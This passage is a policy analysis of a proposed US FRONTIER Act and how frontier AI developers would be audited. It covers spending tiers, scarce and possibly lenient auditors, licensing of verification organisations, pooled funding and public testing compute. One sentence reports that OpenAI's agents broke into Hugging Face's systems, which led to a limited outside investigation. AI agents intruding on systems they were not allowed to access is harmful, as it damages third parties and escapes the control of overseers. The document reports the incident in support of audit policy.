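The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation towards the spending threshold. A developer that spent $980 million on research and training and $30 million on safety would enter the middle tier because of the safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes leaving out activities meant only to reduce risks to society. That would remove a small penalty for being careful, but it would also give developers a reason to label ordinary work as safety work. The change doesn't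 seem worth the arguments over accounting, since a developer this close to the threshold will probably cross it within months anyway.

### Who will check the developers?

Independent evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most of them had no more access than an ordinary user, and a few developers accounted for most of the assessments. Anthropic acknowledged in its June framework that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If many developers need audits at once, the largest can offer evaluators the most money and steady work, so a newcomer may have to wait.

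The FRONTIER Act deals with this shortage for the biggest companies but not for smaller ones. A very large developer does not have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) until a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. A middle-tier developer has to hire an ordinary auditor by a set deadline even if none is available, and would risk the bill's daily fines if it missed that deadline. Congress could fix this by making the middle tier's deadline depend on auditor capacity too.

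More auditors will not help if they are too lenient. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the Illinois law will start a race to the bottom, because developers choose and pay their auditors and will prefer those who cause the least trouble. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow accepted practices, but gives no state agency explicit power to define those terms. Bullock thinks federal rules on auditors' licences, methods and conflicts of interest could prevent a race to the bottom. He later made a similar objection to Anthropic's leaked bill, under which evaluators would only have to register.

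His argument also applies to part of the FRONTIER Act. Auditors in its middle tier need no licence and must meet a standard much like the one in Illinois. The bill forbids financial ties and payments that depend on the result, but a developer that disliked a report could still hire a different auditor the following year. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of how badly financial auditing can fail when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has very few potential clients, so its auditors may depend even more on each one.

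Developers can also weaken an inquiry by controlling its terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Licensing the investigators would not have solved those problems unless the law also gave them a right of access, as the FRONTIER Act would.

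Strict licensing could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because an IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, and evaluators already depend on developers for access and sometimes for funding. An IVO would also need approval for its whole method. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a strong reason to be thorough, but might discourage small organisations from applying.

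The bill tries to keep the market open in several ways. An IVO can subcontract specialised work, though it remains responsible for the result. It would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues warn that without some protection, an evaluator with modest funds might refuse the riskiest models. But this immunity is broad, so evaluators' main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would also report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

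A common fund would better protect both evaluators' independence and small developers. Every covered developer could pay in according to its revenue, and an agency could assign evaluators at random. This would stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators and large developers from outbidding small ones. Anthropic suggested pooled funding and random assignment in June. To increase the supply of evaluators, Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of accreditation, including training for academics, who could do technical work on audits before running them.

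### Help that keeps the safety duties

A fee waiver would do little, because the FRONTIER Act's registration fee covers only the cost of running the register and small developers do not pay it. Publicly funded testing would address a much larger expense. The draft that preceded the bill would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, but that money would also have had to pay for setting standards and overseeing IVOs. If half were left for testing, it could pay for only five of the $10 million programmes in the table, so the agency would have to reserve free testing for developers that could not afford their own.

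With shared tools, the same money could cover more testing. A public agency could maintain a standard set of tests, keeping some questions secret, and lend it to developers so that they would not have to invent their own.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that a public computing grant could partly replace access to a developer's model for some tests, while others would still need the developer to open up its model. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, its access to the model's inner workings and the number of questions it could put to the model. When the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and a larger auditor helped most. When the task was to catch a developer that swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question, access to the inner workings was decisive.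 Both experiments used simple models, so the results may not carry over to frontier audits.

California plans to build a public computing cluster, CalCompute, under SB 53. A fiscal analysis by the California Legislature put the possible cost to the University of California at an "unknown but potentially significant amount". The cluster could host tests for small developers and let academics practise auditing. It would do less to help newcomers reach the frontier, because a single training run at California's threshold could use tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

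A deadline for decisions would be cheaper to provide. If a future licence required approval before release, a deadline would help a young firm with eighteen months of cash far more than a small fee discount. Missing the deadline should not mean automatic approval, since a busy regulator might then let a dangerous model through. Instead, the agency could be required to give written reasons and a new date, and the developer could ask a court for a quick ruling if the agency missed the new date too.
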